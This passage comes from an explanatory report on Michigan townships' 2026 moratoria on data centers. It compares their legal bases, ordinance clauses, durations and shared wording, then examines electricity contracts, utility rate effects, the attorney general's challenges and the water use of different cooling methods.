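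Neither ruling settles the matter. The Orion decision is unpublished and so does not bind other Michigan courts, while Ludington, as a federal judge, was predicting how the state's supreme court would rule. A township that wants to avoid the dispute can adopt its pause as a zoning amendment. The steps differ considerably:

| Form | Before the vote | Publication | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
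| Resolution | No planning commission hearing | None under the zoning act | A court may find that it cannot suspend an ordinance |
| Police-power ordinance | No planning commission hearing; some townships hold two readings | Under general township or city law | A court may treat it as zoning that skipped the required hearing |
| Zoning amendment | Public notice, planning commission hearing and recommendation | Newspaper notice within 15 days after adoption | Township voters can petition for a referendum |
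| Interim zoning ordinance | Planning commission recommendation, county review and a 15-day wait; no hearing | Newspaper notice, as for other zoning | Meant for communities preparing their first zoning ordinance |

Waterford Township used the zoning process for its data center moratorium, listing it on an agenda as a text amendment affecting every district and scheduling a planning commission hearing. York Township, according to its notice in The Sun Times News (2026), followed the publication rule in the Charter Township Act, a separate law for charter townships. For a zoning amendment, the Zoning Enabling Act's publication rules override those in other laws. Those rules require the newspaper notice to give the effective date, the text or a summary of its effect, and a place where people can inspect a copy.

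Sharon Township's pause is harder to classify. The text in The Sun Times News (2026) describes the measure as an ordinance, and the clerk certified it as one, but it ends with the words "RESOLUTION DECLARED ADOPTED." The label alone is unlikely to decide a lawsuit, because courts look at what a measure does, but a developer's lawyer could still argue about it.

If a township adopts a moratorium through zoning, a landowner who hopes to sell to a developer could petition for a referendum, which could suspend the moratorium until the vote. This risk doesn't apply to interim zoning, because the Court of Appeals held in the Benton Township case that a petition would defeat the purpose of a stopgap.

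Dalton and Tomich's lawyers treat interim zoning as the general legal basis for moratoria, with a limit of one year plus two years of renewals. That reading is doubtful for most of the communities that voted in February, because section 404 of the zoning act (Michigan Legislature, *Interim zoning ordinance*, 2006) covers the period when a community is preparing an *initial* zoning ordinance. Sterling Heights and Genoa Township already had zoning ordinances, while Benton Township had been under county zoning and had none of its own.

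Eagle Township adopted an interim zoning ordinance on 21 December 2023 and was still amending it in June 2026, according to Baldori Law. The data center moratorium based on that ordinance runs until 17 February 2027, but the ordinance will be three years old in late December 2026. Unless the township has permanent zoning by then, the ordinance may lapse before the moratorium ends.

If a court voids a pause, officials have to process applications under the old rules, which the board was trying to avoid. The developer may not gain much either. Ludington ordered Ellington Township to apply its existing ordinance but did not order it to approve the turbines. He set no deadline because the ordinance contained none, and by then almost sixteen months had passed. A short moratorium may also expire before a lawsuit over it is resolved, a point MSU Extension makes with an old joke.

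### Garfield Township's procedure

Garfield Township's officials did more than most to prepare for a challenge. In July 2026 the planning commission heard 90 minutes of public comment, mostly against data centers, and recommended a zoning amendment that set out how the township could adopt moratoria in general. The trustees scheduled their own hearing for 11 August. Planning commissioners meanwhile discussed a specific pause on data centers and the reasons for it, but the trustees did not vote on that pause until the general procedure was in place.

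Under the procedure, the township can pause a land use that could harm residents' health, safety, welfare or property. A pause can last twelve months, with one six-month extension. Garfield closely followed MSU Extension's advice to write the authority for a moratorium into the zoning ordinance first, although MSU suggests a shorter limit of six months, with one extension of up to six months. This order should also help Garfield against the arguments that defeated Ellington Township, because its trustees used a power already in their zoning ordinance and had taken the subject through a planning commission.

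The township's case still has weak points. Its zoning ordinance already permitted data centers by right in two industrial districts, so officials could not argue that they had no rules. They argued instead that the rules did not distinguish a small server building from a hyperscale campus. A trustee said she did not think the township had enough land for a hyperscale project, but the moratorium covers data centers of every size, along with cryptocurrency mines.

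The one known applicant, Tom Cervenka, wanted to put a small data center, cooled without water, in an existing industrial building. He had asked the trustees to treat such projects differently from large campuses. The Citizens Research Council warns that a moratorium on all data centers may not withstand a legal challenge and may discourage small, harmless ones. Garfield followed a careful procedure, but a narrower pause would have been easier to defend.

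Supervisor Joe McManus told Milligan that other municipalities had adopted "knee-jerk moratoriums" and were losing in court, but he did not name any. Ellington Township fits the description, but its case was about wind turbines and ended eight years earlier.

### When a developer's rights vest

Cervenka had applied before the pause, but in Michigan applying first does not usually give a developer the right to build under the old rules. That right, called a vested right, generally requires a building permit and substantial construction. In *City of Lansing v Dawley* (1929), the Michigan Supreme Court held that preliminary work, such as ordering plans and surveying the land, was not enough. A developer can therefore spend heavily on land, engineering and application fees and still have to comply with a new ordinance.

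Cervenka's application was also incomplete. Garfield Township's *Zoning Ordinance* gives planning staff ten working days to decide in writing whether an application is complete. If they miss the deadline, the application counts as complete for the purpose of bringing it before the planning commission, but the applicant would still have no permit or building under construction.

The same principle applies in court, where judges generally apply the zoning in force when they decide the case, even if it changed after the developer sued. MSU Extension's *Recent Planning and Zoning Court Decisions* notes two exceptions, one for rights that had already vested and one for rule changes a community made in bad faith and with unjustified delay. The bad-faith exception was at issue again in a 2021 gravel-mining dispute, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Metamora Twp. v. American Aggregates of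 MI, Inc* (2021).

Good faith therefore matters for both the pause and the rules that follow it. If a township receives a complete application for a use it permits by right, delays action on it for months, and then bans that use to defeat the project, the developer might persuade a court to apply the old rules. That would be harder if the township was already studying data centers when the application arrived.

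A developer challenging a moratorium also needs to be clear about its interest in the property. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a challenge partly because the developer had been inconsistent about its property interest, but left the developer free to sue again. A company with only an option to buy farmland may face similar questions in Michigan.

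A data center that is already operating has much stronger protection, because zoning changes cannot force an existing lawful use to stop. Police-power ordinances, however, can apply to existing activities, as MSU Extension's *Zoning and police power ordinances are not the same* explains. A township could therefore adopt a general noise ordinance after a data center opens and enforce it against that data center.

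### How long a pause can last

Michigan law sets no fixed limit on how long an ordinary moratorium can last. Christopher Patterson, the municipal lawyer, told Michigan Public that courts have generally accepted six months to a year. Anema describes six months as common, and MSU Extension expects judges to be skeptical of anything longer than a year. Courts upheld pauses of 182 days in Van Buren Township and 300 days in Orion Township. Ludington thought Ellington's moratorium would probably last at least eighteen months, after an earlier 120-day pause, and doubted it was still a short-term measure.

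Most of the February pauses were initially set within the range of six months to a year, but extensions can push some of them past a year. Detroit's city council wanted two years, which would be well outside that range, though its vote was only a request to the mayor, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council asks mayor to consider data center moratorium* (2026).

What officials do during the pause probably matters as much as its length. A township can explain why it needs another six months if it has held hearings, commissioned a noise study and produced a draft. Without any such work, it will find it hard to show that it was not simply keeping data centers out. MSU Extension recommends that officials base any extension on newly stated facts.

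The Citizens Research Council acknowledges that endless delay could work in practice, because Michigan's grid can supply only a limited number of hyperscale data centers before it needs more generation, and many developers will go elsewhere rather than wait. But the council cites the lawsuit in Wixom as a warning about broad moratoria with too little justification. It also thinks communities may later regret turning away the tax revenue.

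### A short test of validity

No Michigan court has set out a complete test for data center moratoria. The decisions and the lawyers' advice suggest that a pause is likely to survive if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Did officials make written findings about a specific threat to public health, safety or welfare that their existing rules do not address?
2. Does the pause cover only the kinds of data center that pose that threat?
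3. Did the board adopt it by ordinance, with the notice, hearing and publication that zoning requires, or under a procedure already in its zoning ordinance?
4. Does it have fixed start and end dates, preferably no more than a year apart?
5. Are officials using the time to write rules?
6. Will those rules leave a realistic place for a data center, unless the community can show that it has no appropriate site?

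## What the moratorium ordinances say, clause by clause

A court would look to the text of the moratorium to answer most of those questions. The texts are short. Marengo Township's board adopted Ordinance 2026-1 on 24 February 2026. It has eleven introductory clauses and seven numbered sections, and other townships' moratoria share much of its wording.

### Findings

An ordinance usually opens with findings, the facts and purposes the board relies on. Marengo's board found that the township had no rules for data centers, that their water use, energy use and noise raised concerns, and that without rules someone might build one in an unsuitable place. It expected the study to take several months because research on data centers keeps changing. None of the findings is about a particular site, aquifer or power line in the township.

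Big Rapids Charter Township's *Data Center Temporary Moratorium Ordinance* (2026) has much of the same text but omits the finding that existing zoning has no rules for data centers. The board instead cited court decisions, including *Tahoe-Sierra*, and wrote that moratoria of a year or less are "generally presumed to be valid," which is a stronger claim than the Supreme Court made. The missing finding is probably the bigger weakness, since a gap in the rules is the usual justification for a moratorium.

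Sylvan Township's *An Ordinance to Enact a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), from western Washtenaw County, cites significant public concerns about health, safety and welfare but does not identify them. Armada Township's *Moratorium on the Building of Data Centers Within the Township of Armada* (2026), from Macomb County, includes among its reasons that staff and lawyers wanted to review the subject without "other possible legal challenges in the interim." A developer could quote that line as evidence that the board was more worried about lawsuits than about public safety.

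The board in Benzie County's Almira Township tied its findings to local conditions. According to the township's *An Ordinance Imposing a Moratorium on Applications* (2026), every resident depends on groundwater, and a hyperscale data center can use up to five million gallons of water a day, almost thirteen times as much as the township's 3,873 people use. The board also feared that warm discharge water would harm brown trout and cisco, and with them the tourist economy. A developer could dispute the water figure, which is an upper limit, but the findings explain why this township in particular might need different rules.

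Freedom Township, in Washtenaw County, adopted a longer list in March (Swanson, 2026, *Public notice*). It includes wastewater, waste heat, battery fires, tax exemptions and the small number of jobs per acre. The board described data centers as "reputed" to use large amounts of power and water, so on those two points it recorded what people say rather than its own measurements.

### What counts as a data center

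Marengo's board defined a data center as a facility "used primarily for the storage, management, processing, and transmission of digital data." The definition also includes supporting equipment such as generators, cooling systems and substations. The word "primarily" should exclude a server closet in a dentist's office. But the definition sets no minimum size, so the pause applies to a small data center on a building lot as well as a campus on 1,000 acres. The pause also covers "all like operations," which the board did not define.

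Big Rapids has the same definition. Sharon Township's is similar, according to the text in The Sun Times News, but adds any "similar data storage facility." Armada's is the broadest because it includes a facility inside a larger structure. A hospital's new server room seems to meet that definition, though the board may not have meant to block one. The moratorium could be challenged on this point because the board gave no reason to think such rooms threaten anyone. Sylvan's ordinance has no definition, so officials must decide case by case what it covers.

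Few boards separated hyperscale data centers from smaller ones, and those that did so were imprecise. Clark Township's *Resolution Declaring a Moratorium on Cryptocurrency Mining and Hyperscale Data Center Operations* (2025) applies only to the two uses in its title. It forbids permits for any facility "falling under the definition" of either but defines neither. York Township's pause applies to "large-scale commercial data centers," according to The Sun Times News. Almira's board named both "regular and hyperscale" data centers without defining them, but its pause stops both, so the distinction has no effect.

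A moratorium limited to hyperscale projects is easier to justify, but if it sets no threshold in megawatts or square feet, the developer of a medium-sized data center cannot tell whether it applies.

Some boards added cryptocurrency mining, in which operators run large banks of computers to earn digital currency. Clark and Garfield townships did, and Mathews reported that Genoa did too. Solon Township used the term "digital mining." Mining operations use power and make noise much as data centers do, so there is a reasonable case for studying them together. Marengo's clause on "like operations" may cover mining without naming it.

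Port Huron Charter Township's *Ordinance #257*, which the board introduced on 17 August 2026, goes further and pauses "other high resource demand facilities," which it does not define either. Read broadly, the phrase could cover a food-processing plant or a large greenhouse, but the findings give no separate reason for pausing those.

### What has to stop

Marengo's pause applies to the "permitting, consideration, approval, location, erection, construction, and/or installation" of data centers. Officials do the first three and developers do the rest, so the clause could be read as halting work on a building that already has its permits. The developer might by then have a vested right to finish, which would make the clause hard for the township to enforce.

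Sylvan's board stopped only "the acceptance and/or processing of any applications." This clause is narrower and easier to defend because it controls the township's own work and leaves existing construction alone. Sharon's clause is similar but mentions permits and site plans. Almira's is narrower still because it stops officials from *accepting* applications under the zoning ordinance, so they could presumably continue processing one they had accepted earlier.

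Armada's resolution bars both building a data center and "planning for building" one. A township can refuse to review a site plan, but it has no obvious power to stop a company from drawing one, and drawing a plan harms nobody.

A pause can also affect applications that developers have already filed. Erie Township's *Limited Moratorium on the Development of Data Centers Ordinance* (2026), which all five board members voted for, covers "existing applications, if any." It also covers certificates of occupancy, which are normally required before anyone can use a finished building. Dundee Township's *Resolution To Extend Data Center Moratorium to 180 days* (2025) bars officials from processing "new or pending applications." Dundee had a proposal to consider, Project Ironwood, on about 350 acres, according to *Michigan Moratoria*. Genoa's pause applies only to new applications.

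Marengo's ordinance does not mention pending applications, but its ban on "consideration" and "approval" would stop them too. An ordinance that expressly covers pending applications avoids an argument over what the board meant, but it also makes a likely plaintiff of any applicant who has already paid for engineering and fees. The law firm Vorys lists the status of pending projects among the legal issues that moratoria can raise in *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*.

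### How long the pause lasts

The table compares the terms in seven townships. Sylvan's adoption date comes from *Sylvan Township Decides on Data Center Moratorium and New Computers* (Huhman, 2026). Williamstown's terms come from its legal notice in Lansing City Pulse and from Baldori Law, and a dash marks a detail that neither source gives.

| Township | Adopted in 2026 | Length | What can end it early | Extension | Waiver |
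|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marengo | 24 February | 1 year | New data center regulations | By resolution, no limit | Only during an extension |
| Big Rapids | 23 February | 1 year | New data center regulations | By resolution, up to 6 months each time | Only during an extension |
| Williamstown | 11 February | 1 year | New data center regulations | Allowed | — |
| Sharon | 5 February | 12 months | Board decides its rules are sufficient | No provision | None |
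| Sylvan | 13 January | 180 days | New data center ordinance or regulations | By resolution, no limit | None |
| Armada | 14 January | 180 days | A "revision" by the board | Allowed, no limit | None |
| Almira | 28 January | 6 months | Zoning amendment on data centers | Up to two periods of 3 months | None |

Most of these pauses end when new rules take effect. This helps the township by tying the length of the pause to the work that justifies it. Almira's version is the clearest because its pause ends on the effective date of a zoning amendment that "specifically addresses" data centers, which anyone can check. Sharon's board decides whether its own rules are good enough, but this can only shorten the pause because the ordinance also has a fixed end date.

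Marengo's clause is ambiguous about when the pause ends. It sets a term of one year, which the board may extend, "or the Township's implementation of regulations." Unlike the clauses in Sylvan, Sharon, Almira and Erie, it doesn't say that the pause ends on whichever date comes first. If the township had no rules after a year, someone could argue that the pause continued until it did, though a court would probably choose the shorter term.

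A few townships chose longer terms. Stockbridge Township's *Notice of Adoption of Resolution and Ordinance* (2026) announced an 18-month pause in March. Manchester Township, in Washtenaw County, had adopted a two-year pause in October 2025, according to Swanson's *Public notice* (2025). Both exceed the one year that lawyers generally regard as safe, though Stockbridge's pause ends early if the township amends its zoning ordinance.

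### Counting the days in Williamstown

The length alone does not tell a developer when it can apply. Williamstown Township's board adopted its one-year pause on 11 February 2026, but the ordinance took effect only on publication, on 25 February, so the dates work out as follows:

1. From 11 to 24 February the township had an adopted ordinance but no pause in force, and a developer could still have filed an application.
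2. On 25 February the township published the notice and the pause began.
3. One year later, on 25 February 2027, the pause reaches its last day, unless the township extends it or puts new regulations in place first.

Anyone who counted from the vote would expect the pause to end on 11 February 2027, two weeks too soon. (This follows the usual convention that a year ends on its anniversary. Sharon's ordinance does the same, running from 5 February 2026 to 5 February 2027.)

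A 180-day moratorium in Williamstown would have ended on 24 August 2026, one day short of six months. The board would have needed to extend it by then or let developers apply under the old zoning. Two days after 24 August, the planning commission voted 9–0 to postpone the draft data center rules so that it could compare them with a model from the Michigan Townships Association, according to draft minutes that Baldori Law cites.

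The ordinances count their pauses from different dates. Port Huron's lasts until 12 months after "final adoption," but the ordinance takes effect eight days after publication, so the pause is in force for less than a year. Fruitland Township's *Data Center Moratorium Ordinance* (2026) also counts its six months from adoption. Almira's initial six months began when its ordinance took effect on 13 February, the eighth day after publication on 5 February, and ran to 13 August. Both extensions together could prolong the pause to 13 February 2027 at the latest.

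Sharon and Erie townships adopted ordinances with conflicting start dates. Sharon's pause was to begin at 11:59 p.m. on the day of the vote, but another clause makes the ordinance effective on publication, which could hardly have happened by then. Erie's ordinance takes effect the day after publication. The township published a notice on 16 February, which implies a start date of 17 February, but the end of the document gives 16 March. A developer who applied between those dates could argue that no pause was in force. The conflict also makes the pause's end date in 2027 uncertain by almost a month.

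### Extensions

Almira's extension clause is the narrowest of the seven. The board can extend the moratorium three months at a time, and the total cannot exceed a year. Before each extension, the board must find that the planning commission needs more time to finish its study and recommendations, which gives the township a reason it can show a judge.

Big Rapids limits each extension to six months but does not limit how many the board can adopt. Marengo limits neither the length nor the number of extensions. Sylvan allows any extension "appropriate to allow sufficient time" to finish the new rules, which at least ties the delay to a task. Open-ended clauses let a board turn a temporary stop into a long one, and a developer could cite them in a challenge as soon as the moratorium takes effect, though they are not necessarily invalid.

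Freedom's clause allows the board to extend the pause for "additional 180 periods," apparently omitting the word "days" by mistake. Taken literally, that would permit 180 extensions of no stated length. Adding the word would not set an end date, because the clause also allows the pause to continue until the board "is satisfied" with its new rules.

Most of these ordinances authorize the board to extend them by resolution. That authorization should make an extension easier to defend, even though extending by resolution may look like the mistake Ellington Township made with its wind moratorium. A court could still object if a board used the power repeatedly.

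Big Rapids tried to prepare for that argument by providing that its ordinance also counts as a resolution, on the theory that deciding when to accept and review applications is an internal township matter. The board cited a 2021 Michigan Court of Appeals decision, *Metamora Township v American Aggregates*, to support adopting moratoria by resolution. The theory fits a refusal to schedule applications, but the moratorium also bars construction and installation, which are not internal matters.

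### Waivers and penalties

In Marengo, a landowner can apply for a waiver, or exception, only if the board extends the moratorium. The landowner must then prove "immediate and irreparable harm" at a public hearing, and the board may grant only the relief needed to prevent that harm. An owner who can still farm the land or sell it for another use would struggle to meet that standard. Big Rapids has nearly the same clause.

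Other townships offered relief from the start. The draft of Howell Township's *Data Center Moratorium* (2025) let the board grant a reasonable waiver that would not affect health and safety. Pittsfield Township's resolution allowed owners to petition for an exception, according to The Saline Post's *Pittsfield Township Considers Moratorium on the Approval Data Centers*. Lodi's pause also has an appeal process.

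Freedom's ordinance has the most detailed appeal procedure. An owner files a written appeal with the clerk, and the board hears it at its next regular meeting if that meeting is at least 21 days away. The owner has to show that the moratorium leaves the property with no viable economic use or violates state or federal law. The board must make findings and, if the owner is right, grant enough relief to fix the problem. Few owners would succeed, but one with a serious hardship could take it to the board before going to court. During the first year of Marengo's moratorium, an owner in the same position can only wait or sue.

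The texts from Marengo, Big Rapids, Sharon, Sylvan, Armada and Almira contain no penalties. Officials can refuse applications without them, but their absence makes it harder to enforce the clauses in Marengo, Big Rapids and Armada that forbid construction. A township that found someone building a data center would have to rely on its other ordinances or go to court.

### Shared wording

Marengo's and Williamstown's legal notices are almost identical apart from names, dates and contact details. Both announce an "Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium," list the same seven forbidden acts in the same order, and give the same purpose. Manchester's October 2025 notice, the earliest known example, has the same title and the same sentence with a two-year term. Williamstown and Marengo may have copied it, or all three may have started from the same lawyer's form.

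Pittsfield, Springfield and Erie townships used another sentence in common. It bars new data centers from being "accepted for review, considered, approved, or otherwise allowed," according to the Pittsfield and Erie texts and a GovTech report on Springfield. The three boards are unlikely to have come up with this wording independently, because it is slightly odd to write of accepting data centers for review when officials accept applications for them.

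Port Huron's ordinance repeated Sylvan's findings nearly word for word seven months later. Both call a moratorium "a common and legitimate tool to preserve the status quo." Fruitland's ordinance shares a passage about public debate with them. Wayland Township's *Zoning Ordinance Amendment to Enact a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), a draft with similar wording, still had blanks for the ordinance number, chapter and adoption date.

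Howell's draft includes most of Marengo's list of forbidden acts. Like Sylvan's text, it refers to a "legitimate public purpose" in assessing regulation, and like Sharon's, it uses the phrase "productive and healthy development."

None of these documents names its original author. Foster Swift, a law firm that advises Michigan municipalities, says it recently helped many of them with short moratoria. That work could explain the repetition, but so could clerks copying from neighboring townships' websites, and nothing connects the firm to a particular text.

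Copying is normal in local government and does not make an ordinance invalid. It saves a small township legal fees, and a clause on severability or publication works equally well anywhere. But findings are supposed to explain why this community needs a pause. If a board's findings match those of a township across the state, a developer can ask what local evidence the board considered before it voted, and the township will need minutes, studies or testimony to answer.

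## Electricity, water and noise: the boards' reasons and the evidence

Boards repeatedly cited electricity, water and noise as reasons for pausing data centers. The case for local action is strongest on noise, because no state or federal agency regulates it. Water use depends mostly on how a data center cools its chips. The effect on electric bills depends on contracts that the Michigan Public Service Commission approves and townships cannot change. None of Michigan's hyperscale data centers was operating by September 2026, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, so most of the figures are forecasts or come from other states.

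### How much power the Saline Township campus needs

The Saline Township campus has a contract for 1,383 megawatts, which most accounts round to 1.4 gigawatts. WKAR's figure of 1.1 million homes matches a rate of 80,000 homes per 100 megawatts, but this doesn't independently confirm the figure because both numbers come from the same comparison.

Household consumption is a better check on WKAR's comparison of the campus to 1.1 million homes. A constant load of 1,383 megawatts uses about a billion kilowatt-hours a month, or roughly 920 for each of those homes. *MPSC Approves $242M Rate Hike for DTE* (Rajkovic, 2026) bases a typical customer's bill on only 500 kilowatt-hours a month. At that rate, the campus would use as much electricity as two million homes at full load, or 1.6 million at 80 percent. WKAR's comparison is therefore more likely too low than too high for DTE's customers.

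DTE's statement that the campus equals a quarter of its capacity is harder to accept as worded. DTE serves the Detroit region, yet the statement implies a total capacity of about 5,500 megawatts, only 17 percent of Michigan's generating capacity. A quarter is more plausible as a share of DTE's average load. Homes and offices use much less power at night than on a hot afternoon, but a data center runs around the clock, so its share of the electricity DTE sells is larger than its share of peak demand.

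Local officials worry about the grid's reliability as well as electricity bills. In CLOSUP's *Impact of large-scale data centers on reliability of the electric grid*, a University of Michigan survey of local governments, 53 percent of officials expected large data centers to make the grid less reliable. Only 7 percent expected an improvement, and 18 percent did not know.

State rules reduce this risk. According to the University of Michigan guide, every electricity supplier must prove each year that it has planned enough resources to meet its customers' needs four years ahead. For the Saline Township campus, the Michigan Public Service Commission also required DTE to cut the data center's power before anyone else's if a shortage forces it to disconnect customers. The commission wrote in *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) that a lack of generating capacity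 has not forced such disconnections in Michigan since the regional electricity market began.

### When a new customer lowers or raises rates

A utility has large fixed costs, such as power lines and plants, which it recovers through the price of each kilowatt-hour. If those costs are $1 billion a year and the utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour includes 10 cents of fixed cost. If a data center then buys another 2 billion and the utility can supply them with its existing lines and plants, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for all customers.

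But if the utility has to build, and this adds $200 million a year in costs, the price returns to 10 cents and other customers gain nothing. Any cost above that raises their bills, unless the data center pays the difference. They can also lose if the utility builds for a data center that then closes or uses less power than its owner promised, because someone still has to pay for the plant.

The University of Michigan guide cites reports of rate increases in Virginia and Ohio, which have many data centers, but also a nationwide study in which states with growing electricity demand typically saw lower rates than the others. The guide cautions that it is hard to tell what rates would have been without the data centers. Grid maintenance and expansion were already pushing up residential prices.

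Michigan also approved an electricity rate increase in the month of the votes. On 19 February 2026 the commission allowed DTE to collect another $242.4 million a year, less than half of what the utility had requested, partly for grid upgrades and tree trimming. Rajkovic put the cost to a typical household at $4.93 a month. Builders were still pouring foundations at the Saline Township campus, so the increase is poor evidence that data centers raise bills, but it may help explain why residents feared another increase.

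A new data center's effect on rates in DTE's territory may depend on whether others were built first. DTE's chief executive, Joi Harris, said in October 2025 that the Saline Township campus would not require new fossil fuel generation, but that each large data center after it could require a new natural gas plant (Planet Detroit, 2025). If she is right, a favorable rate estimate for Saline Township is weak evidence of how the next project would affect rates.

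New gas plants would also make Michigan's climate targets harder to meet. State law requires utilities to get half their power from renewable sources in 2030 and all of it from clean sources by 2040, but lets fossil fuel plants keep running if there is not enough capacity to meet demand. The commission ordered DTE to calculate what it would need with and without the Saline Township campus, and to look for ways to keep any extra compliance costs from falling unfairly on other customers.

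### The contracts for Saline Township and Google

On 18 December 2025 the commission conditionally approved two contracts between DTE and Green Chile Ventures, a subsidiary of Oracle. One covers the electricity supply until February 2045, according to DTE Electric's application, and the other covers batteries.

On 1 October 2026, the commission approved DTE's contracts for Google's one-gigawatt data center in Van Buren Township. *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (Allnutt, 2026) reports the main protections for other customers. The table compares both supply deals with the standard terms for DTE's large customers.

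| Term | Standard large customer | Saline Township campus | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 5 years | 19 years | 20 years |
| Minimum bill, as a share of contracted demand | 50–60% | 80% | 80% |
| Further guarantee | No explicit exit payment | Exit payment of up to 10 years' minimum bills | 15-year payment guarantee |

If the Saline Township campus used only half the power it contracted for, Oracle's subsidiary would still pay for 80 percent of the contracted amount. If the campus closed after five years, 14 years would remain on the contract, and the exit payment would cover no more than ten of them. Another of the commission's conditions requires DTE to bear any cost of serving the campus that it cannot recover from the subsidiary. This matters most if the subsidiary goes bankrupt and cannot make the exit payment.

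The subsidiary also pays over 15 years for 1,383 megawatts of batteries, which DTE will use on its grid. In March 2026 the Michigan Public Service Commission (2026) approved the first 332 megawatts, at sites in Branch, Montcalm and Gratiot counties. Because batteries only store electricity, they help meet peaks in demand rather than the campus's constant demand. The commission left the method of recovering the batteries' cost to later rate cases.

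DTE calculated that the Saline Township deal would bring its other customers a net benefit of about $300 million. The commission accepted that the campus would help pay fixed costs that existing customers would otherwise bear alone. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because DTE blacked out much of the contracts.

Consumers Energy, another large Michigan utility, has standing rules for data centers instead of relying on separate contracts. The rules apply to customers of 100 megawatts or more and require contracts of at least 15 years, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission (2025). Such rules are new because utilities didn't need them before. When Consumers Energy amended its rate to add them, the largest customer on that rate used 28 megawatts. The commission also told DTE to propose standard terms for very large customers within 90 days of the Saline Township approval.

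### Attorney General Nessel's challenges

Dana Nessel, Michigan's attorney general, represents utility customers before the commission. She wanted it to review the Saline Township contracts in a contested case, a formal proceeding in which her office and other groups could examine the full documents and test DTE's claims. The commission instead used an *ex parte* process, which has no such hearing. State law allows this if the decision will not increase customers' rates or the cost of serving them.

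The commission found that the contracts met this test and pointed out that it had approved special contracts for Ford, Fiat Chrysler and the University of Michigan. Nessel argues that DTE, in its own filings, projected a higher cost of service for at least one group of customers. If a court agrees, the commission's main reason for skipping the hearing fails, even if the deal benefits customers overall.

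Nessel also disputes whether DTE accepted the condition that it absorb unrecovered costs. DTE sent the commission a letter of acceptance on 15 January 2026, but she argued in *AG Nessel Files Motion to Reopen ‘Conditional Approval’ of DTE Data Center* (Michigan Attorney General, 2026) that the letter did not match the order. The dispute matters because other customers could be left with costs that the exit payment does not cover.

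On 27 March the commission refused to rehear or reopen the case. It ruled that Nessel and the other petitioners lacked standing to seek a rehearing and had not identified an error or new evidence that would justify one (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2026). Nessel took the case to the Michigan Court of Appeals in April. The Michigan Environmental Council, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club and the Great Lakes Renewable Energy Association also appealed, according to Earthjustice's *Brief of Appellants*.

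In a brief filed on 6 August, Nessel asked the court to cancel the approval and send the contracts back for a contested case, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026). Environmental groups argued that the process had exposed customers to nearly $500 million in upfront costs without open review, Davidson (2026) reported. That figure does not directly contradict DTE's estimate of a $300 million benefit, but the timing is important because customers could face costs early and gain later. The appeal was still pending that month, and the commission had granted none of Nessel's requests.

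Her challenge to the Google contracts is also mainly about timing. DTE compares costs and benefits over the whole 20-year term, so other customers can lose money in some years if they gain enough in others. Suppose that for four years a data center paid $50 million a year less than it cost to serve, and for the other 16 years it paid $20 million a year more. Other customers would gain $120 million over the full term, but they would have paid an extra $200 million during those four years.

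Nessel's office says the commission concedes that other customers will subsidize Google's data center from 2035 to 2038, according to The Alpena News' *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE’s Google data center contracts* (2026). In her petition for a rehearing, filed by 10 November, Nessel asks for better tracking of costs and stronger guarantees. This is an advocate's account of the order, but if it is accurate, residents who expect data centers to raise their bills are right about those four years, regardless of the effect over 20 years.

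### Why one data center uses 150 times as much water as another

The University of Michigan guide gives the same figure as Almira Township's board, up to five million gallons of water a day, but only for some of the most water-intensive hyperscale data centers. Michigan's two large projects differ enormously:

| | Power | Cooling | Water per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almira's finding | Not specified | Not specified | Up to 5 million gallons | Groundwater |
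| Google, Van Buren Township | 1,000 megawatts | Evaporative | May exceed 3 million gallons | Great Lakes Water Authority |
| Saline Township campus | 1,383 megawatts | Closed-loop | About 20,000 gallons | On-site wells |

Google's data center could use at least 150 times as much water as the Saline Township campus while drawing less power. Per megawatt, it could use about 200 times as much.

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. An evaporative cooling system removes that heat by turning water into vapor, which escapes, so the operator has to keep adding water. Evaporating one gallon removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so three million gallons would remove almost a third of the heat that a one-gigawatt data center produces in a day at full load. Google's figure is physically plausible, and a campus of that size could use more than five million gallons a day.

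A closed-loop system recirculates the same water past the chips, while chillers and fans transfer the heat to the outside air. It needs little new water but uses more electricity and currently costs more. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan compares the 20,000 gallons expected at Saline Township, which include water for bathrooms and landscaping, to the amount used by about four restaurants.

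What Almira's board described could therefore happen, but only with some kinds of cooling. Almira's residents use about 390,000 gallons of water a day, by the township's own figures, and a campus like the one in Saline Township would add only about 5 percent.

The effect of a data center's water use also depends on the source. The Great Lakes Water Authority can supply more than 1.5 billion gallons a day, so Google's three million would be about 0.2 percent of its capacity. Van Buren Township expects the extra revenue to help hold down residents' water rates. The same demand could be a serious problem for a rural aquifer, so Almira had better grounds for concern than a suburb with water from the Great Lakes.

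Requiring closed-loop cooling saves water but increases the electric load, a trade-off for residents who worry about both. It also moves some of the water use to power plants, many of which need water for cooling. Data centers across the United States consumed about 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023 and 211 billion through their electricity, according to the University of Michigan guide. Wind and solar power avoid most of this indirect use.

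A landowner needs approval from Michigan's Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy (EGLE) before running pumps that can draw 70 gallons of water a minute, or about 100,000 gallons a day. New withdrawals of more than two million gallons a day need a further permit. The department checks for harm to nearby streams and rivers, which may not reassure a household worried about its own well. The consent judgment in Saline Township was intended to address that worry by making the developer pay for damage to neighbors' wells.

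A city or township water system has to keep enough capacity for its existing customers, and the same withdrawal rules apply if a data center's demand makes the system pump more.

Almira's board also feared that warm discharge would harm fish. Evaporative cooling systems produce wastewater that can contain chemicals used to control bacteria, and a small treatment plant may be unable to handle it. A data center needs a state permit to discharge into a river or lake, and a permit or exemption to discharge into groundwater. If it uses the public sewer, it may also need a permit from the local system. Closed-loop cooling avoids most of this wastewater.

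### Noise

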